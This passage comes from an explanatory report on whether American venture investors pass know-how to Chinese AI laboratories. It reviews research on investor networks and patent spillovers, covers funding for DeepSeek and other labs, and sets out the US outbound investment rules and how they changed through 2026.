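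An investment ban, though, would remove the whole venture capital firm, while a partner's death leaves the firm's other partners and contacts in place. A ban might therefore cost the company even the hiring help that a colleague could easily take over after a death, unless its next investor could provide it.

Prominence, one of the benefits on the Treasury's list, may do more for the investor than for the companies it already holds. In *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) collected the career histories of more than 100,000 people at American venture capital firms and studied the effect of appearing on the Midas List, *Forbes* magazine's annual ranking of the top 100 investors. They estimated how *Forbes* compiled the ranking so that they could compare investors who narrowly made the list with those who narrowly missed it. Those who made it were about 10 per cent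 more successful with their investments over the next few years. The gain came from new investments, while the companies they already held did no better, which suggests that fame gave the investors access to more promising companies.

The comparison isn't exact, because the reconstructed ranking correctly identified the American investors on the list only about 60 per cent of the time. It also measures only the effect of a little extra fame on people who were already near the top of their profession. A respected foreign investor's name could still do more for an unknown start-up whose other backers have no reputation.

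### Recruiting through investors' networks

Help with recruitment bears most directly on know-how, because investors who can't train models themselves may still know people who can. *More than Money* (Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and Xuan, 2019) examined the boards of venture-backed companies in the United States and abroad. Investors received a board seat in 43.9 per cent of cases (61.5 per cent for lead investors and 35 per cent for the others). After an investor joined the board, the company tended to recruit managers and other directors from that investor's network. Successful and well-connected investors did most of this recruiting.

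An investor with a large network of managers and outside directors was also more likely to get a board seat, and the size of the network mattered about as much as a successful record. Founders may value these contacts when choosing board members. But Amornsiripanitch and colleagues call the recruiting results simple correlations, and they did not test whether companies that hired through these networks performed better. A company that is about to expand might attract both a well-connected director and experienced managers, even if neither recruited the other.

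Investors help companies hire, partly by providing information about candidates. *Venture Capital as Human Resource Management* describes how venture capitalists learn which senior managers are good at their jobs and use that knowledge to place them in other companies, both among the companies they own and through contacts at other venture capital firms. A manager's ability is hard to judge from a CV, so a report from somebody who has watched the person run a company for three years could prevent an expensive mistake.

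The same would be true of an engineer who claims to have kept a large training run stable. But these studies mostly follow managers and directors. Whether an investor's network helps a laboratory train better models depends on who is in it. Sales directors and finance chiefs will help the laboratory sell its models and manage its money, which may eventually pay for more chips, but they won't supply the judgement about small experiments that a frontier training run requires.

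Some investors do have relevant experience. Gompers and Mukharlyamov found in *Transferable Skills?* (2022) that venture capitalists who had been successful founders had a success rate 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had never founded a company, while unsuccessful founders had a rate 4 points lower. The successful founders also had access to better companies, but this did not explain the whole difference, and a further test suggested that they helped their companies more after investing. This is some evidence that a person can carry the skill of building a company from one business to another. Such people are fairly rare, however. In Jackson and Strebulaev's data, a quarter of American venture capitalists had worked at a start-up, but only 7.5 per cent had founded or led a successful one.

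### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

Active investors seem to improve their companies, but the measured effects are modest and mostly concern management and fundraising. The evidence is also old, with Sørensen's data ending in 1995 and the airline data in 2006, long before large language models. Neither study measured anything like the time a company needs to match a rival's technology. Patents are a particularly poor guide to progress in AI, where much of the important knowledge is either in published papers or in companies' private files.

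Whether these findings apply to an AI company probably depends more on the company's age than on the age of the data. In the airline study, the effect on patents was about 4.5 times as large for early-stage companies. A new AI company with six researchers and no experienced manager might gain a lot from an investor who can find a chief operating officer and introduce it to its next backers. A laboratory with hundreds of staff can hire its own recruiters, and its researchers will almost certainly know more about training models than anyone on its board.

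Some investors now offer AI companies access to chips, a form of help too new for earlier studies to have covered. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large American venture capital firm, does this for start-ups through a programme called Oxygen. Clark reported in *Andreessen Horowitz Is Building a Stash of More Than 20,000 GPUs* that the firm had secured thousands of AI chips, was renting them to its portfolio companies, and planned to have more than 20,000. By September 2025 the programme had grown from a single planned cluster to several, according to Mascarenhas (2025), and the firm was offering the use of its servers, alongside cash, in return for shares.

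The planned total is larger than the about 16,000 chips Meta used to train Llama 3, but many start-ups have to share it. The arrangement may suit small companies better than those trying to reach the frontier.

Most of the case for Oxygen's usefulness comes from a16z itself. Its *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile* presents the programme as a way for start-ups to get enough computing capacity when they need it, at a price they can afford. *Investing in Volta*, also from a16z, explains why they might struggle to do so alone. Large cloud companies can make the five-year commitments that secure chips and power, while a start-up typically has funding for 18 months at a time and so pays more, waits longer and gets less flexible terms. This is plausible, but a16z has investments to promote. There seems to be no independent study of whether companies in the programme build better models than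 similar companies outside it, and even less evidence on investors who lend AI companies recruiters or engineers.

If the firm is right about the shortage, chips from an investor can be worth more than their price in cash. Suppose a start-up has $50 million but would have to wait six months for chips. An investor with a cluster ready to use would save it six months, which another $50 million might not. The cluster would save almost no time if the start-up could rent the same chips elsewhere the next day. An American fund could not freely offer this help to a Chinese company, because separate US rules restrict Chinese access to advanced chips.

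## Does know-how travel between companies and countries through shared investors?

A fund with shares in 30 start-ups hears about each one's problems and can introduce an engineer at one to the founder of another. If this also happens across borders, a Chinese laboratory and American companies could learn from each other through an American fund that has invested in both.

### Exchanges inside one investor's portfolio

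In *Exchanges of innovation resources inside venture capital portfolios*, González-Uribe (2020) compared companies that joined an investor's portfolio with similar companies outside it. After a company joined, several measures of exchange between it and the other portfolio companies rose by an average of 60 per cent relative to the outsiders. The importance of this increase depends on how common exchanges were before. For example, if five in every thousand pairs of companies had exchanged something, the number would rise to eight.

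The study supports three ways this happens. In a carve-out, entrepreneurs sell or split off a unit that works on a new technology. In spawning, they start a new venture, and in recycling, they reuse one company's assets in another company in the portfolio. All three move people or property. The investor has to know who might want them, but doesn't have to understand the technology.

Investors may choose companies that already suit the rest of their portfolio, in which case some of these exchanges would have happened anyway. González-Uribe addresses this problem by using growth in state pension funds, a method explained in an early draft, *Venture Capital and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (2012). Public pension funds are among the largest backers of American venture capital, and both they and venture capitalists prefer to invest near home. When a state's pension fund grows, some local companies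 therefore get investment sooner for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

A growing pension fund might also be a sign of a booming local economy, so the draft compares patents from the same state and counts only citations from other states. *Venture capital and innovation*, a summary of González-Uribe's dissertation, states the remaining assumption that any change in a state's opportunities affects comparable local patents equally. The published study reports that the 60 per cent increase also holds where investors have little bargaining power and few conflicts of interest, which makes it less likely that investors were just forcing one company to give up assets to another.

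The draft measured something narrower, citations to 2,336 patents that 752 American companies had applied for at least two years before their first venture funding. The investors therefore could not have improved the inventions. After the investment, citations to these patents rose by 18.9 per cent relative to similar patents. The increase seemed to be larger among companies with the same investor, partly because inventors moved between them. But companies with no link to the investor also cited the patents more often. González-Uribe suggests that the investment showed other inventors that the technology had commercial value. If so, an investor can help knowledge spread just by drawing attention to something already published.

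### When the companies are rivals

Sharing an investor is riskier for companies that compete. Alarm.com, for example, sued the investment firm ABS Capital Partners for misuse of confidential information after the firm backed a direct competitor. Leccese (2025) mentions the case in *Strategic Investment in Competitors*, which examines how American-style venture investors treat rival start-ups in their portfolios.

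Leccese's model shows why an investor might help one rival and not the other. A company that succeeds alone is worth *R* to the investor. If both succeed, competition reduces the value of each to *R*(1 − φ), where φ measures how intense the competition is and lies between 0.5 and 1. If the companies have independent chances of success *q*₁ and *q*₂, the investor expects

value = *R* × (*q*₁ + *q*₂ − 2φ*q*₁*q*₂)

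Slightly raising the first company's chance of success therefore changes the total in proportion to 1 − 2φ*q*₂. If φ is 0.8 and the second company has a 30 per cent chance of success, this expression is 0.52, so helping the first company pays. If that chance is 70 per cent, the expression is −0.12, and helping would lose the investor money. At the lowest φ in the model, helping pays unless the other company is certain to succeed. An American fund with stakes in two AI companies that sell mainly in different countries might similarly have little commercial reason to keep know-how from either.

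Leccese tested the model on technology start-ups that raised money between 2008 and 2021, using an algorithm to sort them into about 200 lines of business. Start-ups did worse after their investor backed a competitor. Competitors that the investor backed later raised at least 48 per cent more venture capital than start-ups that shared no investor with a rival. When an investor backed two competitors within a short time of each other, both benefited.

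We would expect this pattern if investors passed the first company's secrets to the second, but it doesn't show that they did. Leccese measured fundraising, and investors may have learned about the market from their first investment and then chosen a better company. Fear of leakage can also affect what spreads. Dessí and Yin's *Venture Capital and Knowledge Transfer* presents a theoretical model in which an investor can bring a company useful knowledge but can also pass its ideas to others in the portfolio. In the model, the risk of leakage influences whether entrepreneurs accept venture capital and whether they patent their inventions.

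### Foreign corporations that learn from American start-ups

Large corporations often invest in start-ups to learn from them. *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (Ma, 2016) found that they typically start after their own innovation has deteriorated. They can also learn from start-ups that fail. *From Failure to Innovation* (Zhang, 2025) reports that corporate investors are more likely to cite a failed start-up's patents when those patents cover technology that is new to them. Individuals seem to learn from investing in a similar way. *Learning by Investing* reports that people who invested in a venture fund later founded more companies than people whose chosen fund never launched.

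Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2020) looked for this kind of learning across borders in *Fencing off Silicon Valley*. They identified 344 foreign corporations from 32 countries that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. Japanese corporations supplied about a quarter of the money. Corporations tended to invest in technologies where their home countries were behind the United States, which is consistent with trying to catch up.

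The researchers found that after a corporation made its country's first investment in an American start-up with patents in a given technology class, the country's patents in that class rose by 17 per cent and its citations to patents in that class rose by 31 per cent, relative to a comparison class. If a Japanese corporation invested in a start-up with battery patents, for example, their difference-in-differences method would compare the change in Japan's battery patents with the change in another Japanese technology class that had a similar record over the previous five years but no such investment. The investment and comparison classes had not diverged significantly in the five years before the investment. The researchers counted only patents filed in the United States.

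These percentages are logarithmic estimates, which the researchers mostly treat as ordinary percentages. Converted properly, they are about 19 and 37 per cent. The gain is smaller when measured in number of patents. Countries averaged about 51 patents a year in the classes they went on to invest in, and gained 4.7 a year, or 9 per cent. The logarithmic estimate is probably higher because it gives small classes as much weight as large ones.

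Once a start-up had patents to cite, the chance that the corporation investing in it cited one in a given year also rose, from about 4 to 7.7 per cent. This comparison has no control group, but it is better evidence that the investor learned something than a countrywide rise in patenting.

The estimates are much larger for China, where patents in the relevant classes rose by about 49 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for all countries on the same scale, and citations rose by about 88 per cent. But the Chinese sample has only 1,940 observations, compared with 38,678 in the full sample, and most of the investments were recent. Given the margin of error, the increase in Chinese patents could be between about 19 and 86 per cent, so the true effect could be close to the average for all countries.

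In *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows* (2024), Akcigit and colleagues state that their results are correlations. Their first comparison accounts for anything that affects a whole country. A second, between each country and another that had not invested in the same technology, accounts for anything that affects a technology everywhere, and it gave similar results. Neither rules out a change specific to one country and one technology. For example, if the Chinese government decided to promote a particular field, Chinese companies might both invest in American start-ups and file more patents, even if the investors learned nothing.

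The estimated effect on patents was about twice as large in fields that draw heavily on academic research. Akcigit and colleagues expected this, because frontier research is harder to absorb without contact with the people who do it. Their explanation fits Collins's finding that laser builders needed to visit a working laboratory. It is also relevant to AI, where companies draw heavily on recent research.

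### When should a government deter foreign investors?

Foreign investment can also keep a company going when nobody at home will fund it. Kateeva, a start-up based on research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made equipment for manufacturing screens. Its American investors grew impatient with its slow progress, and in 2016 it raised $88 million, mostly from Chinese investors, including the screen makers BOE and TCL. Three years later it ran short of cash and took a Chinese loan that gave Chinese investors control of its board.

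Akcigit and colleagues built a model of this dilemma. Each industry has a leading company in one country and a follower in the other. An entrepreneur in the leading country has an idea that would improve on the leader's technology, and first looks for money at home. If nobody there provides it, the follower invests if it expects to gain more from profits and learning than the investment costs. If the follower doesn't invest either, the idea goes unused.

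In the model, advances reach a follower about every 24 months on average if it has not invested, and about every 22 months if it has. The two-month difference is an assumption the researchers based on patent counts and earlier research, not a measured reduction in capability lag.

The leading country's government can make foreign investment more expensive. That slows the follower's learning but leaves more domestic ideas without funding. The government also has to consider a security cost that private investors ignore:

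security cost = χ × (share of foreign companies with a stake)² × national output

where χ sets how serious the threat is. Because the formula squares the share, doubling the number of foreign investors makes the cost four times as large.

The best policy depends heavily on the security cost. When the researchers set it at 1.6 per cent of national output, roughly what the United States spent on developing and deploying nuclear weapons over five decades, the government's best policy was to lower barriers to foreign investors by 52 per cent. At 2.3 per cent, the best policy was to raise them. Other assumptions also change the result. For example, if knowledge already spreads quickly without investment, the best reduction at the lower security cost is only 10 per cent.

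The model's estimate of the benefit of foreign money also seems too high for AI. In the model, an idea that could displace a leading company has only a 9.3 per cent chance of finding money at home, whereas foreign corporations supplied less than 4 per cent of American venture capital in 2015. Akcigit and colleagues reply that this money may matter more in neglected fields such as computer hardware. But a promising AI company with several American investors competing to fund it would lose little if the government turned away a foreign investor. The same would apply to a Chinese company with plenty of domestic investors if Beijing turned away a foreign shareholder for fear that it would learn from the company.

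### Knowledge that follows American investors home

Know-how can also flow towards the investor's country when the investor is a venture capital fund with no products of its own. Qiu's *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers* covers 776 foreign companies in 28 countries that received their first American venture investment between 2000 and 2017. About three-fifths were in Canada, Israel or the United Kingdom, and only 23 were in mainland China.

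Qiu compared citations to patents that the companies had applied for before the American investor arrived with citations to similar patents from the same country. The chance that an American organisation would cite one of the companies' patents in a given year rose by 3.5 percentage points from 18.9 per cent, an increase of about 18 per cent. Citations from third countries did not rise, though they should have if American investors had merely picked the best inventions.

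Qiu then asked which American companies were responsible. Venture capitalists often invest alongside other firms, so each has a network of past partners. Qiu left out companies that the investor had backed, because it might have chosen the foreign company to suit them. Among American patents that cited either the foreign company's patent or a very similar one, those from companies backed by the investor's past partners became about 2.6 percentage points more likely to cite the foreign company's patent. The starting likelihood across all the patents compared was 2.8 per cent. Companies one step further away in the network showed no such increase, nor did companies in the investor's city.

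For example, the American firm Alta Partners invested in the Swedish drug company Biovitrum in 2005. Three years later Array BioPharma, which was backed by some of Alta's past partners, became the first American company to cite a Biovitrum patent on a method for joining chemical rings. Array used the method in a diabetes drug programme. The next American citation came in 2014.

The investor network seems to matter most when other routes for know-how are weak. Qiu repeated the test with East Coast funds that invested in West Coast companies and found no significant effect. Within the United States, people can learn about new technology from colleagues, friends and new recruits, so a connection through an investor may add little.

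Qiu also found that, after the foreign investment, companies backed by the investor's past partners produced about 10 per cent more patents in total than companies one step further away. This result is harder to accept at face value. The average investor had more than 800 such indirect connections among American companies with patents, and it would be surprising if one deal with a small foreign company raised the output of so many others by a tenth. Qiu compared companies in the same industry with similar patenting records, but some of the difference may still come from the quality of their other investors. The 22 per cent rise in patents in the foreign company's own fields is more convincing evidence that the connected companies learned from it.

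### Which way does the knowledge flow?

The US outbound investment rule is based on the concern that Chinese companies learn from their American investors, but studies of cross-border investment mostly measure what investors learn from the companies they invest in.

| Source | Who has the knowledge | Who gains it |
|---|---|---|
| González-Uribe | Companies that share an investor | Other companies in the same portfolio |
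| Leccese | Possibly the first of two rivals, though the study measures only funding | Possibly the rival that joins later |
| Akcigit and colleagues | American start-ups | Foreign corporate investors and their countries |
| Qiu | Foreign start-ups | American companies in the investor's network |
| The outbound rule's assumption | American investors and their contacts | Chinese companies |

The results of Akcigit and colleagues are still some evidence for the American government's concern. They suggest that owning part of a company can create contact through which knowledge crosses borders, and knowledge could pass either way in the same meetings. Like a foreign corporation, a Chinese AI laboratory has engineers who can use what they hear.

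But an investor can pass on know-how only if it has some to teach. The foreign corporations that Akcigit and colleagues studied invested in American start-ups working on technology where the corporations' own countries were behind. A typical American venture fund knows less about training models than a Chinese laboratory's staff, so its technical value would have to come from its contacts or from other companies it has backed. An American AI company that bought shares in a Chinese laboratory would be a much closer reversal of the cases in the study, as would a fund that also owned part of a leading American laboratory and learned about its methods.

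González-Uribe's findings make this second possibility more plausible, because exchanges among portfolio companies can benefit new members as well as existing ones. But the 2012 draft covered only American companies, and inventors can move between those without a visa. An engineer in San Francisco can't move as easily to a company in Beijing with the same investor.

Qiu's results also suggest a possible drawback to restricting outbound investment. If American funds bring knowledge home from foreign companies, a ban would stop that as well as any benefit to the foreign companies. The loss would matter more in fields where Chinese companies are ahead, though 23 Chinese companies are too few to show how much Americans have learned from China this way.

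None of these studies directly tested whether shared investors spread know-how. A direct test would follow Chinese companies before and after an American fund invested, to see whether they began to use the methods of the fund's American companies, or hire from them, sooner than similar Chinese companies without the fund.

### What patents miss in AI

Patents are convenient for tracing know-how because each one has a date, an owner, a technology class and a list of earlier work. Applicants also have legal reasons to choose their citations carefully. As Qiu points out, they must tell the American patent office about relevant earlier inventions they know of, and a needless citation can later help a rival prove in court that the applicant knew of the rival's patent.

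A citation may still reflect awareness of an earlier patent more than learning from it. Patent examiners add references that applicants left out, so the inventor may never have read the cited patent. Patents are also public, so an engineer can read one without meeting its owner. A citation can't show whether an investor helped pass on the know-how that the patent leaves out.

Patents are particularly uninformative about software. Only about 29 per cent of the venture-backed companies in the database Akcigit and colleagues used had an American patent. González-Uribe found that software and internet companies were under-represented among companies with patents, since they often rely on trade secrets instead. Akcigit and colleagues note that software patents have since become common, but AI companies still spread many of their methods through papers and code. For instance, another laboratory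 could use DeepSeek's published training formula without this appearing in any patent record.

These gaps could make the effect of investment look too small or too large. If an American investor told a Chinese laboratory which of two unpublished training methods had failed elsewhere, the advice could save months of work and never appear in a patent. But a Chinese corporation preparing to sell in the United States might invest in American start-ups and file American patents as part of the same plan. Its patent count would rise even if it had learned nothing from the start-ups.

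Annual patent counts are also too coarse to measure the capability lag. If a conversation with an investor helped a laboratory match a rival's model in five months instead of eight, both dates could fall in the same year. To detect the difference, researchers would need to know when the laboratory first tried the method and where it got the idea, but companies rarely publish this information.

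## Did American investors build China's AI companies, and what do limits on them stop?

American investors backed about 250 Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. But most of China's leading AI labs were founded after those deals, and DeepSeek released the models that made it famous before it took money from outside investors.

### American money from 2015 to 2021

CSET found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies over those seven years, 17 per cent of the 2,299 deals it could find. The rounds they joined raised $40.2 billion, 37 per cent of the $110 billion raised by all Chinese AI companies. CSET did not know how much of the $40.2 billion came from American investors. An American fund that put $5 million into a $200 million round would add the full $200 million to that total.

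The true American share is therefore below 37 per cent. If Americans supplied a quarter of the money in the rounds they joined, their share would be about 9 per cent, and if they supplied half, about 18 per cent. CSET described Chinese investors as dominant. Chinese investors with no foreign partners made 92 per cent of the deals that Americans did not join and supplied at least 71 per cent of the money in those deals.

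CSET's totals also imply that the average round with an American investor raised about $100 million, compared with about $37 million for rounds without one. An American investor's reputation may have attracted other investors, as the Treasury's argument about intangible benefits would predict, or American funds may have preferred companies that were already popular.

The stage of the deals gives the Treasury's argument more support. Venture capital stages, which include the first money a company raises, accounted for 91 per cent of the American deals. Studies of American start-ups suggest that an active investor makes the most difference to companies at this stage. CSET assumed that the Chinese companies gained expertise this way, but did not measure whether they did.

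CSET's figures also mostly describe an earlier generation of companies, many of which worked on facial recognition or self-driving cars. Zhipu was founded in 2019 and MiniMax at the end of 2021, while DeepSeek and Moonshot started in 2023, after CSET's data end. Some engineers from the earlier companies may have later trained large language models, but counting investments in those companies doesn't measure how much the engineers learned there.

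American investors probably contributed more through the internet companies that now run AI laboratories. Yahoo paid $1 billion for about 40 per cent of Alibaba in 2005, and the Pennsylvania trading firm Susquehanna was an early backer of ByteDance. Alibaba and ByteDance now fund AI research from their large existing businesses, and in 2024 Alibaba also bought over a third of Moonshot. Some of today's AI spending therefore comes from online shopping and video businesses that American investors helped fund, and rules about new investments can't undo that. But Tencent's most important early foreign shareholder was the South African media group Naspers, so even then a promising Chinese company could find foreign money outside the United States.

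### Who paid for DeepSeek

Until 2026, all of DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also started, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 in this period. No venture capital firm had bought a stake, so what DeepSeek knew about training models came from its staff, published work and other companies' models.

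This changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists the main contributors:

| Investor | Billion yuan | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | 40% |
| Tencent | 10 | 20% |
| CATL | 5 | 10% |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | 3 each | 6% each |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 1 | 2% |

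The reported size of the round comes from a company filing as well as from unnamed sources. A Chinese luggage maker had invested through a private equity fund and had to tell its shareholders. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) took both the round's size of 50 billion yuan and the valuation of more than 350 billion yuan from that filing.

Most of DeepSeek's investors had to invest through a partnership managed by Liang, where they had no votes and could not sell for five years, The Decoder reports. Only the state AI fund invested directly and kept its votes. The partnership's terms are almost the opposite of those in an ordinary venture deal. Liang evidently thought the company could do without its investors' advice. Given these terms, the investors in the partnership probably had little influence on DeepSeek's research.

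The second round in the autumn brought in many more investors, who own 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek through a shared investment company, according to Yicai Global. Tencent and funds backed by CATL again contributed the most, at about 9.6 per cent of the round each, followed by China Mobile and a Citic Securities company at 7.7 per cent each. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan, then raised its target twice as demand grew. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, described the round as part of an effort to keep up with Western companies.

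IDG Capital, which invested in both rounds, began in the 1990s as the Chinese venture business of International Data Group, a publisher in Massachusetts. It now operates independently. It invested three billion yuan in the first round, 6 per cent of the total. Company records list funds such as IDG as shareholders but don't show whose money the funds manage, so Americans may hold a small indirect share. But the largest named contributors to both rounds are all Chinese.

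### Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Sequoia's former China arm

HongShan is the closest link between American venture capital and the other independent laboratories. It was the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, until Sequoia announced in June 2023 that it would split the business off. HongShan has backed Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, usually alongside Chinese internet companies.

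It's hard to say how American that help was. HongShan's partners had built careers in China under Sequoia's name, and some of the money they managed came from American institutions. After the split, the same people could still judge founders, find executives and introduce companies to their next investors. The split cut Sequoia's financial interest and its daily contact with the Chinese partners, but much of the skill of running a venture fund had already moved to China and stayed there.

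State investors have become more important since then. Lazarus (2026), *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, cites figures from the data company PitchBook showing that government-linked investors joined more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. Before 2018, they joined fewer than ten a year. Lazarus describes some of the biggest rounds as anchored by state-backed money, alongside private Chinese investors. Moonshot raised $700 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $10 billion, and StepFun, another Chinese laboratory, reportedly raised $717 million.

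The state's part can be overstated. The state AI fund supplied only 2 per cent of the money in DeepSeek's first round, according to TMTPost's figures for the completed round, though its voting rights may matter more than its cash. Reports in May 2026 had named a government chip fund as the lead investor, and Lazarus presented the deal as Chinese government funding.

Chinese investors can also provide many of the intangible benefits the Treasury lists. Tencent's backing reassures other investors at least as well as an American fund's would, and China Mobile can offer customers and data centres. But neither is an obvious source of introductions to engineers in California or to American customers. If American investors offered anything Chinese laboratories can't easily replace, it was probably those contacts.

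### What happened when American money withdrew

The leading labs don't seem to have run short of money. By May 2026 Moonshot was seeking another $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, less than five months after investors valued it at $10 billion. DeepSeek's valuation rose from about $52 billion to $91.7 billion between its two funding rounds.

Annual funding for Chinese AI companies fell from $23.3 billion in 2021, the peak year in PitchBook's data, to between $10 billion and $11 billion from 2024 onwards. The American rule can't have caused most of this fall, because it didn't take effect until January 2025. Some American funds may have left early, since the White House had announced its plans in August 2023. But Beijing's campaign against its own internet companies and China's slower economy also put investors off, and PitchBook's totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

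At the same time, the median deal grew from $4 million in 2020 to $7.4 million in 2026. Total funding has halved while the typical deal has grown, which suggests that fewer companies are getting funded. If losing American investors harmed anyone, it may have been start-ups that nobody has heard of, including some that never got started and so can't appear on a list of China's leading laboratories. This is the best remaining argument that American withdrawal slowed Chinese AI. Testing it would take data on founders who looked for money and failed to find it.

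The evidence suggests, however, that the laboratories nearest the frontier did not depend on American money. If they had, its withdrawal should have left them smaller, later or poorer, but they have instead raised record sums. Fortune (2026) reported in July that there was a pause in DeepSeek's second fundraising after a transcript of a meeting with Liang spread online. According to Chinese media, Liang had spoken of the company's dependence on Nvidia's chips and of China's persistent lag behind the United States. Bloomberg could not confirm that the transcript was real. If it was, Liang was worried about problems that the new investors' money could not easily solve.

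### How the American limits developed

Some members of Congress have worried since 2016 that American investors pass technology and know-how to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The government already reviewed foreign purchases of American companies but had no general power over American purchases abroad.

On August 9, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which set up limits on American investment in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The order declared a national emergency, which a president has to renew every year. It also gave intangible benefits a legal role by naming them among the things that China could exploit. When the Treasury Department drafted the detailed rule in 2024, it targeted investments likely to carry "both capital and intangible benefits".

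The rule is aimed at Americans who supply both money and advice. It mostly exempts those who supply only money by buying shares on a stock exchange, and it does not cover those who supply only advice, because they make no investment to regulate.

The rule took effect on January 2, 2025. Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, must be reported to the Treasury, or is exempt. The Treasury doesn't review or approve individual deals. Investors who miss a relevant fact after a reasonable and careful inquiry will not normally be liable, but those who avoid finding out may be.

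For AI, the rule uses two kinds of test. One is what the system is for, with military, intelligence and mass surveillance uses among those that lead to a ban. The other is how many calculations the developer used to train it. Above 10²⁵ operations, American investment in the developer is banned, and above 10²³ the investor must notify the Treasury. (The limit is lower for systems trained mainly on biological data.)

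These numbers can be checked against DeepSeek-V3, which the company released a week before the rule took effect. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion such weights and 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the amount that would trigger the ban. Unless DeepSeek had failed one of the tests on use, an American fund could have bought shares in the company that had just alarmed Washington, provided it sent the Treasury a form afterwards.

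A fixed compute threshold also becomes easier to stay under as methods improve. If a new technique halves the compute needed for a given level of performance, a company at the limit can build a model that would previously have needed twice as much compute.

Congress put the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the act keeps most of the existing prohibitions and adds countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and technologies, including hypersonic systems and supercomputing. It changes nothing until the Treasury issues new regulations.

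The Treasury proposed those regulations on October 22, 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) describes the main change for AI, a ban on investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", the proposal's name for an AI system. According to Rhodium Group, the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The proposal drops the compute thresholds, which Rhodium attributes to the difficulty of finding one number that identifies advanced models while the technology changes so fast.

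| | Rule in force since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Ban or notice, depending on use and training compute | Ban for any AI system |
| Companies based outside China | Covered mainly through registration, headquarters or majority ownership | Also covered if their main business is in China or a Chinese person can direct their management |
| American executives at foreign firms | May not direct a banned deal | Must also report any notifiable deal they direct |
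| Purchases of listed shares | Exempt | Exempt |

Wiseman and Tang report that the proposal would not cover investments of $50,000 or less. The comment period closes on December 7, 2026, and the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027.

### What the investment rule catches

The rule works well against one kind of transfer. An American venture fund can't lawfully buy shares in a private Chinese company training a very large model, take a board seat and introduce the founders to its contacts. Blocking the purchase also removes the fund's main reason to help the company.

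The current rule does less about smaller developers. Where it requires only notice, investors notify Treasury after the deal closes, and the advice and introductions go ahead. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, for AI and semiconductors together. That is just under five a month, about the same as the monthly number of American AI deals in CSET's data. The two counts cover different kinds of deal, so they can't show whether American investment has fallen, but they do show that the rule hasn't driven American investors out of China completely.

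A ban on investment in any AI developer would fit the Treasury's reasoning better in this respect, because advice matters most to young companies, which have usually not trained anything large. A compute threshold tightens the restriction as a company grows and needs its investors' help less. However, the wider ban would also stop American investment in Chinese companies that make warehouse robots or shopping assistants, most of which have little to do with the frontier.

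Another gap is that the Treasury's prohibitions do not cover deals already completed, so a fund that bought shares in 2022 can keep its board seat and go on giving advice. The company loses a possible source of new money but keeps the adviser whose know-how the rule was meant to withhold. This gap will shrink as early investors sell their shares or come to own a smaller part of the company.

The rule also doesn't cover help that involves no investment. A former venture capitalist can advise a Chinese laboratory for a fee, recommend a head of engineering, or answer a founder's calls. Hiring is also outside the rule, so a Chinese laboratory that can't sell shares to a fund in California can still recruit one of the fund's employees. Other American laws restrict some technical help, particularly with advanced chips, but not general business help.

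The limits deliberately exempt some passive investment. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the exemption for listed shares lets Americans buy their stock on the exchange. The current rule also exempts some limited partners, who put money into a fund and let its managers choose the companies. They qualify if they commit no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises not to use their money for a covered deal. The fund can keep that promise and still invest in a laboratory by using another client's money there and spending the exempt partner's money elsewhere.

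These exemptions make sense if the danger comes from know-how, but much less if it comes from the money itself, as critics such as Scissors believe. The COINS Act has moved the official reasoning partly towards the critics' view. Congress referred to countries exploiting American capital, and the Treasury's 2026 proposal repeats this alongside its older argument about intangible benefits. But the proposal still exempts stock purchases and does not extend the limits on passive investment.

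The rule does not cover investors from other countries unless Americans control or direct them. A fund in Singapore or Abu Dhabi can buy the stake that an American fund had to refuse, and may have partners who trained as investors in Silicon Valley. Rhodium expects the US government to press its trading partners to adopt similar controls, partly for this reason.

### American executives abroad and the first penalty

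The Treasury has tried to narrow this gap by placing duties on people as well as companies. An American who holds a senior job at a foreign firm may not knowingly direct a deal that would be illegal for an American firm (Dechert, *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, 2026). Suppose the only American among four partners at a Singapore fund learns that the fund wants to invest in a Chinese laboratory covered by the ban. The American must stay out of the decision, but the other three partners can approve it.

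The October proposal would add a duty for American partners at foreign funds to tell the Treasury personally about deals they direct that are legal but require notice, even if the fund itself has no duty to report them. This may make little difference for AI companies, because the proposal would ban nearly all direct investment in them and leave few deals that require only notice. It would matter more for certain chip companies. Rhodium expects the new duty to complicate how these partners withdraw from decisions.

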